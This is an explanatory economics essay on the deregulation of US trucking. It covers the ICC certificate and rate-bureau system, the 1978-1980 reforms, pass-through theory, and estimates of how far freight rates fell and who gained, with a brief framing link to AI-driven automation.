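# Who gained when US trucking costs fell: the evidence from deregulation and what it says about AI

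## How US trucking was regulated and then opened to competition

When an industry's costs fall, the gains can go to the businesses that buy from it, the consumers who buy from those businesses, the industry's owners or its workers, and usually more than one of these groups gets a share. US trucking is a useful case for studying how the gains are divided. From 1935 until the late 1970s, a federal agency, the Interstate Commerce Commission (ICC), decided which companies could haul freight between states and had a large say in what they charged. Between 1978 and 1980, the ICC and Congress opened the industry to competition. Freight rates fell, and economists have since studied who gained.

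People now ask the same question about artificial intelligence, which many companies expect to lower the cost of office work, programming and, in time, driving. *The Window of Opportunity in Trucking* (Phenomenal World, 2026) argues for a new union drive among truckers, partly because drivers who organise before autonomous trucks spread could still claim a share of the productivity gains. The two cases differ in that trucking rates fell after a change in the law, not after the arrival of a new machine.

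### The system of 1935

Congress put trucking under the ICC with the Motor Carrier Act of 1935. The agency had overseen the railroads since 1887, and the railroads wanted trucks to face the same controls. According to GAO (1978), the auditing arm of Congress, railroads charged high rates on manufactured goods and low rates on bulk freight such as farm products and minerals. Truckers matched the high rates, offered faster door-to-door service, and took the valuable traffic. Even so, 37 bills to regulate motor carriers failed in the decade before 1935. Support for regulation grew during the Depression, when unemployed men bought trucks on instalment plans, many with little idea of their own costs, and rate wars followed. By 1935 some of the larger truckers and shippers (the businesses that pay to have goods moved) had joined the campaign for control.

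The system centred on the operating certificate, a permit to carry given goods on given routes. Carriers already at work on 1 June 1935 could claim one under a "grandfather" clause, but the ICC made them prove what they had hauled and where. Nelson (1965), in *The Effects of Entry Control in Surface Transport*, counts about 90,000 such claims, most of which the agency could not settle before 1941. While it waited, a carrier had to keep up every part of its old business or risk losing the right to carry goods it had hauled in 1935.

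Newcomers faced much stricter requirements. An applicant had to show that the public needed the new service, that existing carriers could not provide it equally well, and that it would not harm those carriers. Existing carriers could protest the application. In a 1936 case the ICC ruled that established carriers should normally keep all the traffic they could handle adequately. A year later it ruled that an offer of lower rates was not evidence that existing service was inadequate. This second ruling may have been the most important rule for prices, because it meant that a shipper could not bring in a new carrier on the ground that it was cheaper.

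Thomas Gale Moore, an economist who served on President Reagan's Council of Economic Advisers, writes in Econlib that a carrier that already held a certificate could defeat an application by saying it was willing to do the work, even if it had never offered to before. In practice, carriers entered a market by buying another carrier's certificate, and by the 1970s these sold for hundreds of thousands of dollars.

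The ICC did not see itself as running a closed shop. George Stafford, its chairman in 1975, said that the agency granted a high percentage of applications and that more than 500 carriers entered each year. That is compatible with the critics' account, because a typical grant was so narrow. The best-known examples come from Carter, in *Trucking Industry Deregulation Message to the Congress Transmitting Proposed Legislation*, which President Jimmy Carter sent with his reform bill in 1979. Carter was selling a bill and no doubt picked the silliest cases. Still, they show how the rules worked:

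- Garrett Freight Lines could haul from Denver to Albuquerque, 442 miles apart by interstate highway, only by way of Salt Lake City.
- Consolidated Freightways had to drive 37 percent further than necessary between Minneapolis and Dallas. When it asked in 1974 to go direct, the ICC refused, because the better service would hurt carriers already on the route.
- One certificate covered bananas, and pineapples only when mixed with loads of bananas.

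Many certificates also barred carriers from taking paying freight on the return trip. By Carter's figures, only half of those awarded as late as 1975 allowed it. How much waste this caused is less clear than reformers claimed. A 1976 ICC survey, cited by GAO, found that trucks under ICC authority ran empty for 16.2 percent of their miles, against 27.3 percent for trucks that companies ran to carry their own goods. Regulated carriers blamed empty trips on geography, since some regions ship out much more than they take in. But regulation may also have contributed to the higher rate for company trucks, because the rules largely barred those companies from hauling other people's freight on the way home.

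A carrier had to file each rate with the ICC thirty days before using it. Competitors could read the filing and protest, and the ICC normally suspended a protested rate while it investigated. Most carriers set rates together through regional "rate bureaus". This would have been a crime in other industries, but in 1948 Congress overrode President Truman's veto to exempt the practice, known as collective ratemaking, from antitrust law. Any member could still file a lower rate of its own, but *Regulatory Reform and the Trucking Industry* (Breen 1982), written at the Federal Trade Commission, explains that carriers had little to gain from doing so. When a carrier asked its bureau to publish a rate cut, the bureau first notified the other members, who could match the cut before it took effect, so the first carrier gave up revenue without winning customers.

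By the 1950s the Teamsters union had organised roughly 90 percent of long-haul trucking, and in 1964 its president, Jimmy Hoffa, secured the National Master Freight Agreement, a contract covering general-freight carriers across the country. Entry control protected this contract about as well as it protected the carriers. A non-union company that might have undercut the union firms could rarely get a certificate, and a carrier whose main rivals paid the same wages and charged the same rates had little reason to fight a pay rise. Rose (1988), in *An Economic Assessment of Surface Freight Transportation Deregulation*, concludes that regulation held rates above competitive levels and so created rent, meaning pay or profit beyond what it takes to keep a worker or an investor in the business. Trucking owners shared this rent with Teamsters drivers, whose wages were about 50 percent higher than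 those of non-union truckers.

### What the ICC did and did not control

The ICC's rules did not reach the whole industry, and they weighed unevenly on the parts they did reach.

A truckload carrier fills a trailer for one customer and drives it from door to door, which takes a truck and a driver. A less-than-truckload (LTL) carrier needs a network of terminals, because it collects smaller shipments, sorts them at a terminal, sends them on in shared trailers and sorts them again at the other end. Even before reform, the ICC admitted new truckload carriers more readily than new LTL carriers, and truckload shippers often bargained over the rate. Regulation was most restrictive in LTL, where the Master Freight Agreement was also strongest.

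For-hire carriers haul other firms' goods for payment, while private carriers haul their own goods in their own trucks, as Montgomery Ward did then and Walmart does now. Private fleets had to meet safety rules but needed no certificate, so a shipper who disliked the regulated rates could buy trucks instead. Unprocessed farm products were also exempt. According to GAO, ICC-regulated trucks accounted for only 44 percent of intercity truck ton-miles in 1975.

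Owner-operators, drivers who own their trucks and work as independent businesses, numbered about 100,000 in 1973, according to GAO. Some hauled exempt farm goods. They could not carry regulated freight on their own account without a certificate, so about 60,000 leased themselves and their trucks to a carrier that had one.

### Reform from 1978 to 1995

Presidents had talked of loosening the rules since the Eisenhower years. In the 1970s, inflation made any promise of lower prices attractive, and Presidents Ford and Carter appointed ICC commissioners who favoured competition. Langlois (2021), in *An Elephants’ Graveyard*, argues that these appointments weakened the industry's position in Congress. Its allies there had needed only to block bills while the ICC defended the old system, but they had to pass a law to stop the ICC once it began to dismantle that system.

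The Interstate Commerce Commission's *1979 Annual Report* (1979) describes four policy changes. In October 1978 the agency limited who could protest against an application. In November it ruled that companies with private fleets could apply to haul for others. In January 1979 it let contract carriers serve more than eight shippers, the previous limit. In February it announced that it would consider rates when it granted operating rights, which reversed the doctrine of 1937.

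Carter and Senator Edward Kennedy sent Congress a bill in June 1979, and in October the ICC adopted a general policy of easier entry. Howard Cannon, who chaired the Senate Commerce Committee, then warned the commissioners that Congress "was mad as hell", according to a Cato Institute account, and promised them a trucking bill by June 1980 if they held off. Carter signed that bill, the Motor Carrier Act of 1980, on 1 July.

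The Act was milder than Carter's proposal. It wrote most of the ICC's own changes into statute and put some limits on further ones. An applicant now had only to show that its service would meet a public need. Protesters had to prove that entry would be against the public interest, and harm to existing carriers was no longer enough. The Act gave the ICC 180 days to remove requirements that trucks take roundabout routes and to set up a quick procedure for lifting other restrictions. Carriers could raise or lower their rates within a set band without facing a challenge that the new rate was unreasonable. The band was 10 percent in Breen's account and 15 percent in Moore's, and the ICC could widen it. The Act also restricted collective ratemaking in steps, and from 1984 competing carriers could no longer discuss or vote on rates for freight that one carrier hauled the whole way.

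Much of the Act's effect depended on the ICC's interpretation, which was generous. The ICC gave about 5,000 carriers authority to operate nationwide, something it had never done before 1980.

Federal reform did not cover trips within a single state. Years later, according to the Competitive Enterprise Institute's *Intrastate Trucking*, all but eight states still restricted entry and prescribed rates. According to Moore, trucking blue jeans from El Paso to Dallas cost about 40 percent more than shipping them there from Taiwan. In 1994 Congress overrode state control of trucking prices, routes and services with a clause in an aviation law. A second law that year ordered a study of the ICC's remaining functions. The Department of Transportation's *Report on the Functions of the Interstate Commerce Commission* (1995) recommended cutting regulation further, and Congress abolished the ICC at the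 end of 1995.

### Who fought for it and who fought against it

The American Trucking Associations, the main trade body, and the Teamsters union led the opposition to deregulation in ICC hearings, the courts and Congress. They argued publicly that open competition would cause ruinous rate wars and leave a few firms dominant. They also argued that small towns would lose service, because carriers used profits from busy routes to cover the cost of routes with little traffic. However, the trade body's private-fleet and contract-carrier members wanted the restrictions on their own business lifted and would not condemn all reform.

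Large shippers such as Sears, DuPont and Lever Brothers supported deregulation, along with small businesses, Kennedy, and consumer advocates including Ralph Nader. So did owner-operators who wanted to haul regulated freight under their own names. According to Overdrive's *A Fairer Shake*, one of them asked Carter at a town meeting in Massachusetts whether he would let independents compete with the big carriers on equal terms, and Carter promised "substantial deregulation".

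Union drivers and carriers with certificates spent heavily to keep regulation, which suggests that both expected to lose from its end. Shippers expected to gain. The National Federation of Independent Businessmen, speaking for small shippers, lobbied for reform, which is a little hard to reconcile with the claim that regulation protected small customers. But these were forecasts by interested parties, and owner-operators in particular may have guessed wrong.

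### How many carriers came in

The number of firms in interstate trucking fell slowly for four decades to about 16,000 in 1975, then rose to more than 33,000 in 1985, according to Rose. Langlois puts it above 40,000 by 1990. Most early entrants hauled full truckloads, which required no terminals.

Some of these firms already owned trucks when the ICC licensed them. Langlois notes that they included farm-goods haulers, truckers who had worked within one state, and subcontractors. So the doubling overstates the growth in trucking capacity, though it may be a fair measure of the increase in firms able to bid for the same load.

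Phenomenal World reports more than 580,000 authorised interstate carriers in 2025, over 90 percent of them with fewer than ten trucks. This total comes from a Federal Motor Carrier Safety Administration register and includes every registered carrier that owns or leases at least one tractor. The ICC's old totals covered only the firms it regulated, leaving out private fleets (between 113,000 and 150,000 in the 1970s, by GAO's estimate) and owner-operators working under another company's certificate. Because the two counts cover different groups, dividing 580,000 by 16,000 does not measure the effect of deregulation.

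### What else was happening

Trucking reform arrived during a bad recession, which complicates every estimate of its effect on rates, profits and pay. Mabley and Strack, two former ICC analysts writing in 1982, report in *Deregulation* that truck tonnage between cities fell about 18 percent from 1979 to 1980, and that by 1982 it was about a third below its 1979 peak. A slump that deep lowers rates, profits and employment even without reform, so a simple comparison of 1979 with 1982 overstates how much reform reduced rates and how many bankruptcies and job losses it caused. To account for this, Mabley and Strack used the 1975 recession as a comparison. Carriers filed far more independent rate proposals, nearly all of them cuts, in 1980 and 1981 than they had in that recession, so hard times alone cannot explain the change in how they priced.

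Diesel prices rose so fast in 1979 that the ICC ordered a surcharge for owner-operators. Higher fuel prices pushed rates up just as new entrants were pushing them down, which hid some of the effect of competition. When oil prices later fell, cheaper fuel also lowered rates, making the effect of competition look larger than it was.

Reform came in stages, with rulings from 1978, an Act in 1980, the end of most joint pricing in 1984 and the end of state controls a decade later. A study that uses 1980 as its baseline therefore counts almost two years of reform as part of the old regime. This is why Moore measures the fall in rates from 1977, while Rose starts from 1978.

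Two other laws of 1980 also make the effects of trucking deregulation harder to isolate. The Staggers Act freed the railroads, which compete with truckload carriers, to cut their rates. A pension law raised what a unionised carrier owed if it closed down, which probably kept some failing firms in business and makes bankruptcy counts hard to interpret.

Comparing Florida with other states is one way around the timing problem. On 1 July 1980, the day Carter signed the federal Act, Florida dropped all control of entry and rates for trucking inside the state, while most other states kept theirs. Florida's truckers faced the same recession and fuel prices as truckers elsewhere, so the comparison can remove much of the effect of both. But it covers only freight that never left the state, which travels shorter distances than the interstate loads that most of the argument was about.

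## What decides who gains when costs fall

Even a perfect estimate of how far deregulation lowered freight rates would not show who paid for the reduction. A shipper saves the same $20 whether a carrier stops sending its trucks on indirect routes or cuts its drivers' pay. Distinguishing these cases takes some basic economics, much of it from the study of taxes, because a tax on each sale affects a seller in the same way as a rise in cost, and a fall in cost has the opposite effect.

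### How much of a cost cut reaches the customer

Pass-through is the share of a change in cost that shows up in the price the buyer pays. If the cost of a haul falls by $10 for every carrier and the rate falls by $6, pass-through is 60 percent. *Cost pass-through* (2014), RBB Economics' review for Britain's Office of Fair Trading, also describes a second measure, the percentage change in price divided by the percentage change in cost. Suppose a haul costs the carrier $80 and sells for $100, and both the cost and the rate fall by $8. Pass-through in dollars is 100 percent, but the second measure is 0.8, because the cost fell by 10 percent and the rate by 8 percent. A reader could take the 0.8 to mean that the carrier kept a fifth of the saving, when it kept none.

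The simplest case is perfect competition, in which many small carriers sell the same service and none can influence the rate. Pass-through then depends on two elasticities. The elasticity of demand is the percentage by which shippers increase the freight they send when the rate falls by 1 percent, and the elasticity of supply is the percentage by which carriers increase what they offer when the rate rises by 1 percent. The formula is:

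pass-through = supply elasticity ÷ (supply elasticity + demand elasticity)

Suppose every haul becomes $1 cheaper to run. At the old rate, carriers now want to haul more than shippers want to send, so the rate falls. If it falls by 75 cents, shippers want to send more because they save 75 cents a haul, and carriers want to haul more because they keep the other 25 cents. The rate settles when these two increases are equal. With a supply elasticity of 3 and a demand elasticity of 1, that happens at a 75-cent drop, since 1 × 75 equals 3 × 25.

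The larger share of the gain therefore goes to the side that responds less to price. When shippers have a roughly fixed amount of freight to send and carriers can easily add trucks, carriers can win business only from each other, so they bid the rate down and shippers get most of the saving. *Pass-through as an Economic Tool* (Weyl and Fabinger 2012) traces the argument to work by Jenkin in the 1870s. Jenkin also showed that the way a tax is split between buyers and sellers does not depend on which side pays it to the government. The same holds for a saving, whichever side receives it first.

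A carrier with no rivals has a pass-through of one half if each haul costs it the same however many it runs and demand is a straight line, so that each dollar off the rate brings in the same number of extra hauls. For example, a carrier might sell nothing at $180 and gain one haul for every dollar it takes off. If a haul costs $20 to run, its most profitable rate is $100, at which it sells 80 hauls. If the cost falls by $10, the most profitable rate falls by $5, to $95, and it sells 85 hauls. The carrier does not go lower because each cut in the rate also reduces what it earns on the hauls it was already selling.

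Shippers get a third of the gain in this example, even though half of the cost cut reaches the rate. The carrier's profit rises by $825, and shippers gain about $412. Weyl and Fabinger show that, in general, a small cut in a monopolist's cost raises its profit by the full amount of the saving. Customers gain on top of that, from sales that the monopolist's high price had been preventing.

Between these extremes, economists often use a model that goes back to Cournot in 1838. Each of N equal firms decides how much to sell, taking its rivals' sales as given. With straight-line demand and constant costs, pass-through is N/(N+1), which is two-thirds with two firms, 80 percent with four and 90 percent with nine. Each firm considers only the revenue it loses on its own sales when the price falls, not what its rivals lose, so the more firms there are, the less reason each has to limit its sales.

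These figures apply when costs fall for the whole industry. If only one of the N firms cuts its costs, the market price falls by 1/(N+1) of the saving, or 10 percent of it with nine firms. Under perfect competition, the price does not fall at all. A carrier that finds a cheaper way to run its terminals can therefore keep most of the benefit until its rivals copy it.

Pass-through depends heavily on the assumptions about demand and cost. If demand has a constant elasticity of 2 instead of following a straight line, a monopolist charges twice its cost, so a $1 saving lowers the price by $2, and pass-through is 200 percent. Ritz (2019), in *Does competition increase pass-through?*, shows that more competition can lower pass-through if the cost of an extra unit rises steeply as output grows. With straight-line demand, a demand elasticity of 2 and a marginal cost that rises 2 percent for each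 1 percent of extra output, Ritz's formula gives pass-through of 20 percent under perfect competition and 25 percent under monopoly. Trucking costs probably rise this steeply only for short periods, when most trucks and drivers are already busy.

### What entry does in the long run

Over a longer period, when costs fall and rates do not, carriers earn more than they need to stay in business. This attracts new firms, which cut rates to win freight. Entry stops when profits are back to normal, which happens when rates have fallen by about as much as costs. In the competitive formula, easy entry means a very large supply elasticity. With a demand elasticity of 1, pass-through is 90 percent if the supply elasticity is 9, and 99 percent if it is 99.

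New firms pass the full saving on to customers only if they can hire drivers and buy trucks at the going price. If drivers are scarce, new firms bid up their pay, and some of the saving goes to drivers. Pass-through can also differ from 100 percent when each firm has large fixed costs, as a less-than-truckload (LTL) carrier does with its terminals. RBB Economics describes a 1989 model by Besley in which firms enter or leave until none makes a profit. In that model, pass-through is 100 percent when demand is a straight line, and it can be somewhat higher or lower when demand is curved.

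Before 1978 the ICC's entry rules blocked this process at the first step. If costs fell for all the established carriers, they and the Teamsters could therefore keep the savings. Ending entry control would likely help shippers of full truckloads soonest, because that business is the easiest to enter.

The share of a freight saving that reaches consumers is the product of the shares passed on at each stage. If carriers pass on 90 percent of the saving and shippers pass on half of what they receive, consumers get 45 percent.

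### What a worker stands to lose

Drivers' pay is a cost to the carrier, so part of a carrier's savings may be a loss to its drivers. The size of the loss depends on what a driver could earn elsewhere. Suppose two drivers each earn $30 an hour. One could earn $28 as a mechanic, and the other could earn at most $18, in a warehouse. If both lose their driving jobs, the first loses $2 an hour and the second loses $12, leaving aside any time out of work. These alternatives also limit how far competition can push pay down, because the second driver would quit if paid less than $18.

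In the textbook labour market, this gap between pay and the next-best job does not exist. Williams (2015) explains in *Firm-level determinants of wages and productivity* that a wage there depends only on the worker's productivity, not on the employer's profits. Blanchflower, Oswald and Sanfey (1996), in *Wages, Profits, and Rent-Sharing*, describe another approach, in which pay reflects both the employer's profits and the level of unemployment outside. This second view suits trucking around 1980 better, and it also shows why the effect of deregulation on drivers' pay is hard to isolate. Deregulation cut carriers' profits just as the recession made other jobs harder to find, and both would have lowered pay.

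Researchers cannot observe what a union driver would otherwise have earned, so they estimate it from the pay of similar workers. Rose (1987), in *Labor Rent Sharing and Regulation*, compares union drivers with non-union drivers, while Moore, in Econlib, compares union drivers with similar workers in other industries. Both estimate that union drivers earned about 50 percent more before reform, but the two methods can give different results. For instance, if union contracts had also raised non-union drivers' pay, Rose's comparison would understate what union drivers stood to lose. Rose looked for this effect and found little sign of it.

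### Real savings and transfers

A fall in trucking rates can transfer money from one group to another, or it can come from a real saving, where the industry moves the same freight with less labour, fuel or equipment. Rose (1985), in *The Incidence of Regulatory Rents in the Motor Carrier Industry*, lists three places where the extra money from regulated rates could have gone: to the owners of trucking firms, to the Teamsters, or into higher costs. If owners or drivers were receiving the money, a lower rate transfers it from them to shippers. If the money was covering higher costs, shippers can gain without anyone else losing. For example, when a truck no longer has to take a roundabout route, the carrier saves diesel and the driver can spend the hours on something else.

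That last point assumes the driver finds other work. Saving labour is worth only what that labour can produce elsewhere, which may be much less than the wage. Acemoglu and Restrepo (2025) build on this in *Automation and Rent Dissipation*. Suppose a carrier replaces the $30-an-hour driver, whose alternative pays $18, with a machine that costs $27 an hour. The carrier saves $3 and the driver loses $12, so together they are $9 worse off, because the carrier spends $27 to free up labour worth $18. Cutting the driver's pay to $27 would have saved the carrier the same $3 at no cost to the economy as a whole. Using US data from 1980 to 2016, Acemoglu and Restrepo estimate that such losses offset 60 to 90 percent of the productivity gains from automation.

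### A $100 haul

In this invented example, a shipper pays $100 for a haul before reform. Of this, $70 covers what the haul requires: fuel, the truck, the driver's time at market pay and a normal profit. The rest is $20 of pay above the market level, $5 of profit above normal and $5 of waste, such as extra miles driven only because of route restrictions. Reform removes half of the extra pay and all of the extra profit and waste.

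| Part of the rate | Before | After | Who loses the difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Necessary costs and normal profit | $70 | $70 | – |
| Pay above market | $20 | $10 | Driver, $10 |
| Profit above normal | $5 | $0 | Carrier's owners, $5 |
| Waste | $5 | $0 | No one |
| Rate the shipper pays | $100 | $80 | |

The shipper gains $20, of which $15 is a transfer from the driver and the owners. The other $5 is a real saving, so the combined gain on this haul is a quarter of the fall in the rate.

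The example exaggerates how much rent there was to remove. According to Williams, Rose's estimates put total rent in regulated trucking at 5 to 9 percent of industry revenue, compared with 25 percent in the example. They also suggest that the union took 65 to 76 percent of that rent, compared with 80 percent in the example.

The carrier counts the driver's extra pay as a cost, so its books would show costs falling by $15 and its rate falling by $20, an apparent pass-through of 133 percent. The rate falls by more because reform also strengthened competition, which removed the extra profit. The pass-through formulas hold the degree of competition constant, so they leave out this effect. Trucking rates could therefore fall by more than trucking costs even if demand for freight was not unusual.

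Lower rates also bring in more freight. Suppose shippers bought 100 hauls at $100 each and now buy 120 at $80. They gain $2,000 on the original 100, of which $1,500 is transfers and $500 is real savings. The 20 new hauls are each worth at least $80 to shippers but less than $100. If their values are spread evenly across that range, shippers gain an average of $10 per haul, or $200 in all. The drivers of the new hauls also earn $10 per haul above market pay, or another $200. The extra freight therefore raises the net gain to everyone from $500 to $900. Overall, shippers gain $2,200, drivers as a group lose $800, and owners lose $500.

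### What it takes to fill in the table for a real industry

Freight rates alone are not enough to fill in the table. A second $100 haul could include $20 of waste but no extra pay or profit. If reform removes the waste, the rate falls to $80, as before, and the whole $20 is a real saving. Someone who had only the rates could not tell the two hauls apart.

Payroll figures alone don't show whether a carrier used less labor or paid less for it, because its wage bill falls by 10 percent whether it cuts hours or hourly pay by 10 percent. Separating the two requires physical quantities for a given amount of freight: driver hours, gallons of fuel, trucks in use, and loaded and empty miles. Even hours can mislead if a driver is paid by the mile and waits at the loading dock without pay. Paid hours per load can then fall while the driver works as long as before, which makes a transfer from the driver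 look like a real saving.

To fill in the pay row, a researcher needs hourly earnings for union and non-union drivers and for similar workers outside trucking. The profit row requires carriers' returns and an estimate of a normal return on their capital. The price of an operating certificate is also useful, since a buyer would pay for one only if it brought in profits that an open market would not. Valuing the extra freight requires the volume shipped at each rate. The rates must be for comparable loads, because the average can fall when shippers simply send bigger shipments over longer distances.

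All of these figures also need to be compared with what would have happened without reform. RBB Economics warns that analysts may overestimate pass-through if they overlook some relevant cost changes, and underestimate it if they count irrelevant ones. Both mistakes were easy to make because so much else was changing around 1980.

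## Freight rates: what shippers gained and how much reached consumers

Few people dispute that shippers paid less to move a load after 1980, but it is harder to establish how much less, and how much of the fall came from deregulation. The Heritage Foundation called for further reform in *Time to Complete Trucking Deregulation* but conceded that no general index of trucking rates existed. Carriers charged thousands of different rates, depending on the goods, shipment size and route.

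Published tariffs are not a reliable measure of what shippers paid either. Some carriers cut their whole tariff, and Mabley and Strack report that Overnite Transportation cut its by 10 percent, but carriers competed mainly through discounts. Researchers have therefore relied on carriers' average revenue, shippers' recollections, and tariffs adjusted for discounts.

### How far rates fell

In the 1988 assessment, Rose tracks revenue per ton-mile, the income a carrier earns for moving one ton one mile, for two groups of larger ICC-regulated firms. Common carriers served any customer at published rates and hauled both LTL and truckload freight. Contract carriers worked for particular shippers on agreed terms and hauled full truckloads.

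| Cents per ton-mile, 1986 dollars | 1970 | 1975 | 1978 | 1980 | 1982 | 1984 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Common carriers | 20.34 | 17.71 | 16.76 | 17.25 | 16.13 | 14.46 |
| Contract carriers | 18.70 | 15.16 | 16.65 | 15.74 | 13.77 | 12.26 |

From 1978 to 1984, inflation-adjusted revenue per ton-mile fell 14 percent for common carriers and 26 percent for contract carriers. (Rose's text gives 24 percent for contract carriers, but the figures work out to 26.) Rates fell more in truckload freight, where new firms could enter most easily. Common carriers' rates rose 3 percent between 1978 and 1980, while diesel prices rose sharply, then fell 16 percent over the next four years.

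In a 1983 survey by Moore, large shippers reported that real LTL rates had fallen 15 percent and truckload rates 25 percent between 1978 and 1982. The Federal Trade Commission (FTC), citing Moore's work, puts the LTL decline at 12 percent, counted from 1977. Rose's table shows smaller declines from 1978 to 1982, with revenue per ton-mile falling 4 percent for common carriers and 17 percent for contract carriers. Part of the gap may arise because Moore surveyed large shippers, which could demand the biggest discounts.

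Shippers and carriers also answer such surveys differently. In 1985 researchers asked both groups in California what had happened to rates after the state loosened its own rules. Forty percent of shippers said LTL rates had risen by 10 percent or more before adjusting for inflation, but fewer than 10 percent of carriers reported rises that large. For truckload freight, 26 percent of carriers said rates had dropped by at least 10 percent, compared with only 14 percent of shippers. If customers generally notice increases more than cuts, Moore's shippers may have understated their savings.

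Florida made a cleaner break, ending half a century of state control in one step in 1980 (Deffenbaugh and Hayman, *Motor Carrier Deregulation in Florida*). Using detailed tariffs from ten Florida carriers, Blair, Kaserman and McClave (1986) estimated that the rate per ton-mile fell 15 percent, holding fuel prices and shipment characteristics constant. Rose thinks this probably understates the fall, because tariffs leave out discounts. However, the recession may also have pushed rates down, and controls for fuel and shipment type would not remove that effect.

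Other states that deregulated had similar or weaker results. Ming (1985), in *Intrastate Motor Carrier Regulation/Deregulation*, reviewed the early studies and concluded that rates in those states had generally fallen or stayed level.

### What rates would have done without reform

Rates were already falling before the ICC changed its rules. In Rose's table, common carriers' real revenue per ton-mile fell about 2.4 percent a year from 1970 to 1978 and kept falling at the same pace from 1978 to 1984. They earned 14.5 cents per ton-mile in 1984, the same as if the earlier trend had continued, so by this test deregulation had no effect on their average rate.

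Contract carriers' revenue per ton-mile, by contrast, fell about 1.5 percent a year before 1978 and 5 percent a year afterwards. If the earlier trend had continued, they would have earned 15.3 cents per ton-mile in 1984. They earned 12.3 cents, a fifth less.

A simple before-and-after comparison probably overstates the effect of reform, at least for common carriers. But the trend before reform is an unreliable guide to what would have happened without it.

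The estimated effect of deregulation on contract rates depends on the choice of base year. Contract carriers' revenue dropped to 15.16 cents in 1975, a recession year, and recovered to 16.65 by 1978. It fell 4 percent a year from 1970 to 1975, and at that rate would have reached 10.4 cents by 1984. A researcher who used those years could conclude that deregulation had raised contract rates by 18 percent. Nobody argues this, but it shows how sensitive the estimate is to three data points.

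Average revenue per ton-mile can also change when no customer's rate does. LTL freight brings in more per ton-mile than truckload freight, and Rose reports that during the 1970s traffic moved from LTL carriers to cheaper truckload carriers and private fleets. Some of the earlier decline may therefore reflect a change in what trucks were hauling. After reform, trips became longer, which lowers revenue per ton-mile, and loads became lighter, which raises it. Rose does not say which effect was larger.

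Finally, whatever pushed rates down before 1978 might not have lasted. The interstate highway system, for example, was mostly built by then.

Ying and Keeler (1991), in *Pricing in a Deregulated Environment*, avoided extrapolation by modelling costs. They studied the larger common carriers of general freight, the group for which Rose's trend shows no effect. They first used variation in total cost to estimate each carrier's marginal cost, the cost of hauling a little more. They then estimated how rates depended on marginal cost, deregulation, and conditions likely to affect shippers' sensitivity to price, and used the results to simulate rates with and without the reform. They found that deregulation lowered rates from the start and that the effect grew to a conservative 15 to 20 percent by 1983 and 25 to 35 percent by 1985.

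Rose's table and this model can both be right about actual rates and still imply different rates under continued regulation. Common carriers earned 14.93 cents per ton-mile in 1983. If reform had cut that by 15 to 20 percent, they would have earned between 17.6 and 18.7 cents without it, which is 5 to 11 percent more than in 1978. Ying and Keeler's result therefore implies that real rates under the old system would have stopped falling and started to rise. This is plausible, since fuel had become much more expensive and carriers that set rates together could pass the cost on. But it is a model estimate, and other models give different ones. The economist Clifford Winston and co-authors put the effect at 17 percent for LTL and only 3 percent for truckload, which reverses the order in Moore's survey.

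Over a longer period the fall was much larger. The Federal Highway Administration's *Economic Effects of Transportation* puts truck revenue per mile driven at about $2.95 in 1980 and $1.55 in 1999, in 1996 dollars. The agency attributes the drop to deregulation, but its data start in 1980, so they cannot show whether the trend changed after the Act. The steepest decline in the data came in the 1990s, more than ten years after the Act. New trucking networks may have taken that long to build, or the later fall may have had other causes.

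### Regulated and unregulated freight side by side

Another approach compares regulated and unregulated freight in the same year. Both face the same economy and similar fuel prices, so researchers don't have to guess what the 1980s would have looked like under ICC regulation.

Before reform, economists compared regulated rates with rates for goods that Congress had exempted. According to Moore, in Econlib, exempt products moved at rates 20 to 40 percent below those for the same products under ICC control. The regulated rate for cooked poultry was nearly 50 percent higher than the unregulated rate for fresh dressed poultry. When the ICC later ruled that empty beer bottles and kegs were exempt, the cost of hauling them dropped 20 to 30 percent. An advocate collected some of these examples, but the drop for beer containers is hard to attribute to anything but the exemption, because only the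 rule had changed.

After 1980, the states that kept their own controls allowed a broader comparison, and Texas was the best-known case. In October 1989 FTC staff wrote to the Railroad Commission of Texas, which regulated the state's truckers, about a proposal to let carriers vary their rates more widely. The FTC's *Trucking Deregulation in the United States* (2007) repeats the agency's main example, in which shipping a common consumer product between two large Texas cities cost $2.52 a mile, 73 percent more than the $1.46 it cost over a similar distance in the unregulated interstate market. The example covers one product on one pair of routes, and the agency that picked it was arguing for reform. FTC staff also warned elsewhere that published tariffs were an unreliable record of what shippers paid.

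In *The Impact of State Economic Regulation of Motor Carriage*, a study for the Department of Transportation, Allen, Preechemetta and colleagues (1990) compared trucking rates within states with rates across state lines. For each origin city, they chose two destinations with similar populations and at similar distances, one inside the state and one across its border. They took the standard rate for each route and subtracted the usual discount, so any remaining difference should mostly reflect regulation. Interstate rates were lower on average in 20 of the 37 states they studied, including Texas. They found no significant gap in the other 17, perhaps because those states regulated lightly or used their powers to hold rates down.

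Daniel and Kleit (1994), in *Disentangling Regulatory Policy*, used the same data, from spring 1987, to ask which rules did the damage. Their dependent variable was the rate on each in-state route. They allowed for distance and used each state's interstate rates as a measure of local costs such as wages, fuel and congestion. A survey of transport lawyers told them how strictly each state limited entry, how strictly it controlled rates, and whether it exempted joint rate-setting from antitrust law. Their estimates of how much each rule raised rates were:

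| Rule | LTL rates | Truckload rates |
|---|---|---|
| Strict limits on entry | over 20% | no significant effect |
| Antitrust immunity for rate bureaus | over 12% | no significant effect |
| Strict control of rates | over 5% | over 32% |

The LTL column is more trustworthy because Daniel and Kleit had to use class rates, the standard price list for categories of goods, which in 1980 covered 90 percent of LTL common-carrier shipments but only 27 percent of truckload ones. They also had truckload routes for only 17 states. Because nearly every state that controlled rates strictly also limited entry, the 32 percent figure is the effect of adding rate control to entry limits, not of rate control alone.

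These results matter most for the common carriers, whose average rate followed its old trend. If entry limits alone added more than 20 percent to LTL rates inside a state, it is hard to believe that removing them between states had no effect on rates. The comparison across states has its own weakness, because states that kept tight rules may have differed in other ways that also made freight expensive.

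Truckers' behaviour supports the view that the gap was real. Taylor, a logistics professor, describes companies that routinely drove loads across a state line and back so that a trip within one state would escape that state's rate rules. They probably would not have paid for the extra miles if intrastate and interstate rates had been close.

Most of this evidence is consistent with a 15 to 25 percent fall in freight rates due to deregulation by the mid-1980s. The fall may have been larger for less-than-truckload (LTL) freight by 1985, and smaller for truckload freight if Winston's model is right.

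### Which shippers gained most

Large shippers in busy markets did best. Stephen Morrison and Winston concluded in 1999, in a passage the FTC quotes, that these shippers had "undoubtedly gained more" than small shippers in thin markets. In Florida, rates fell further in large markets than in small ones. Rose notes that LTL rates fell less than truckload rates, and in some cases increased, so small shippers paid more relative to large ones.

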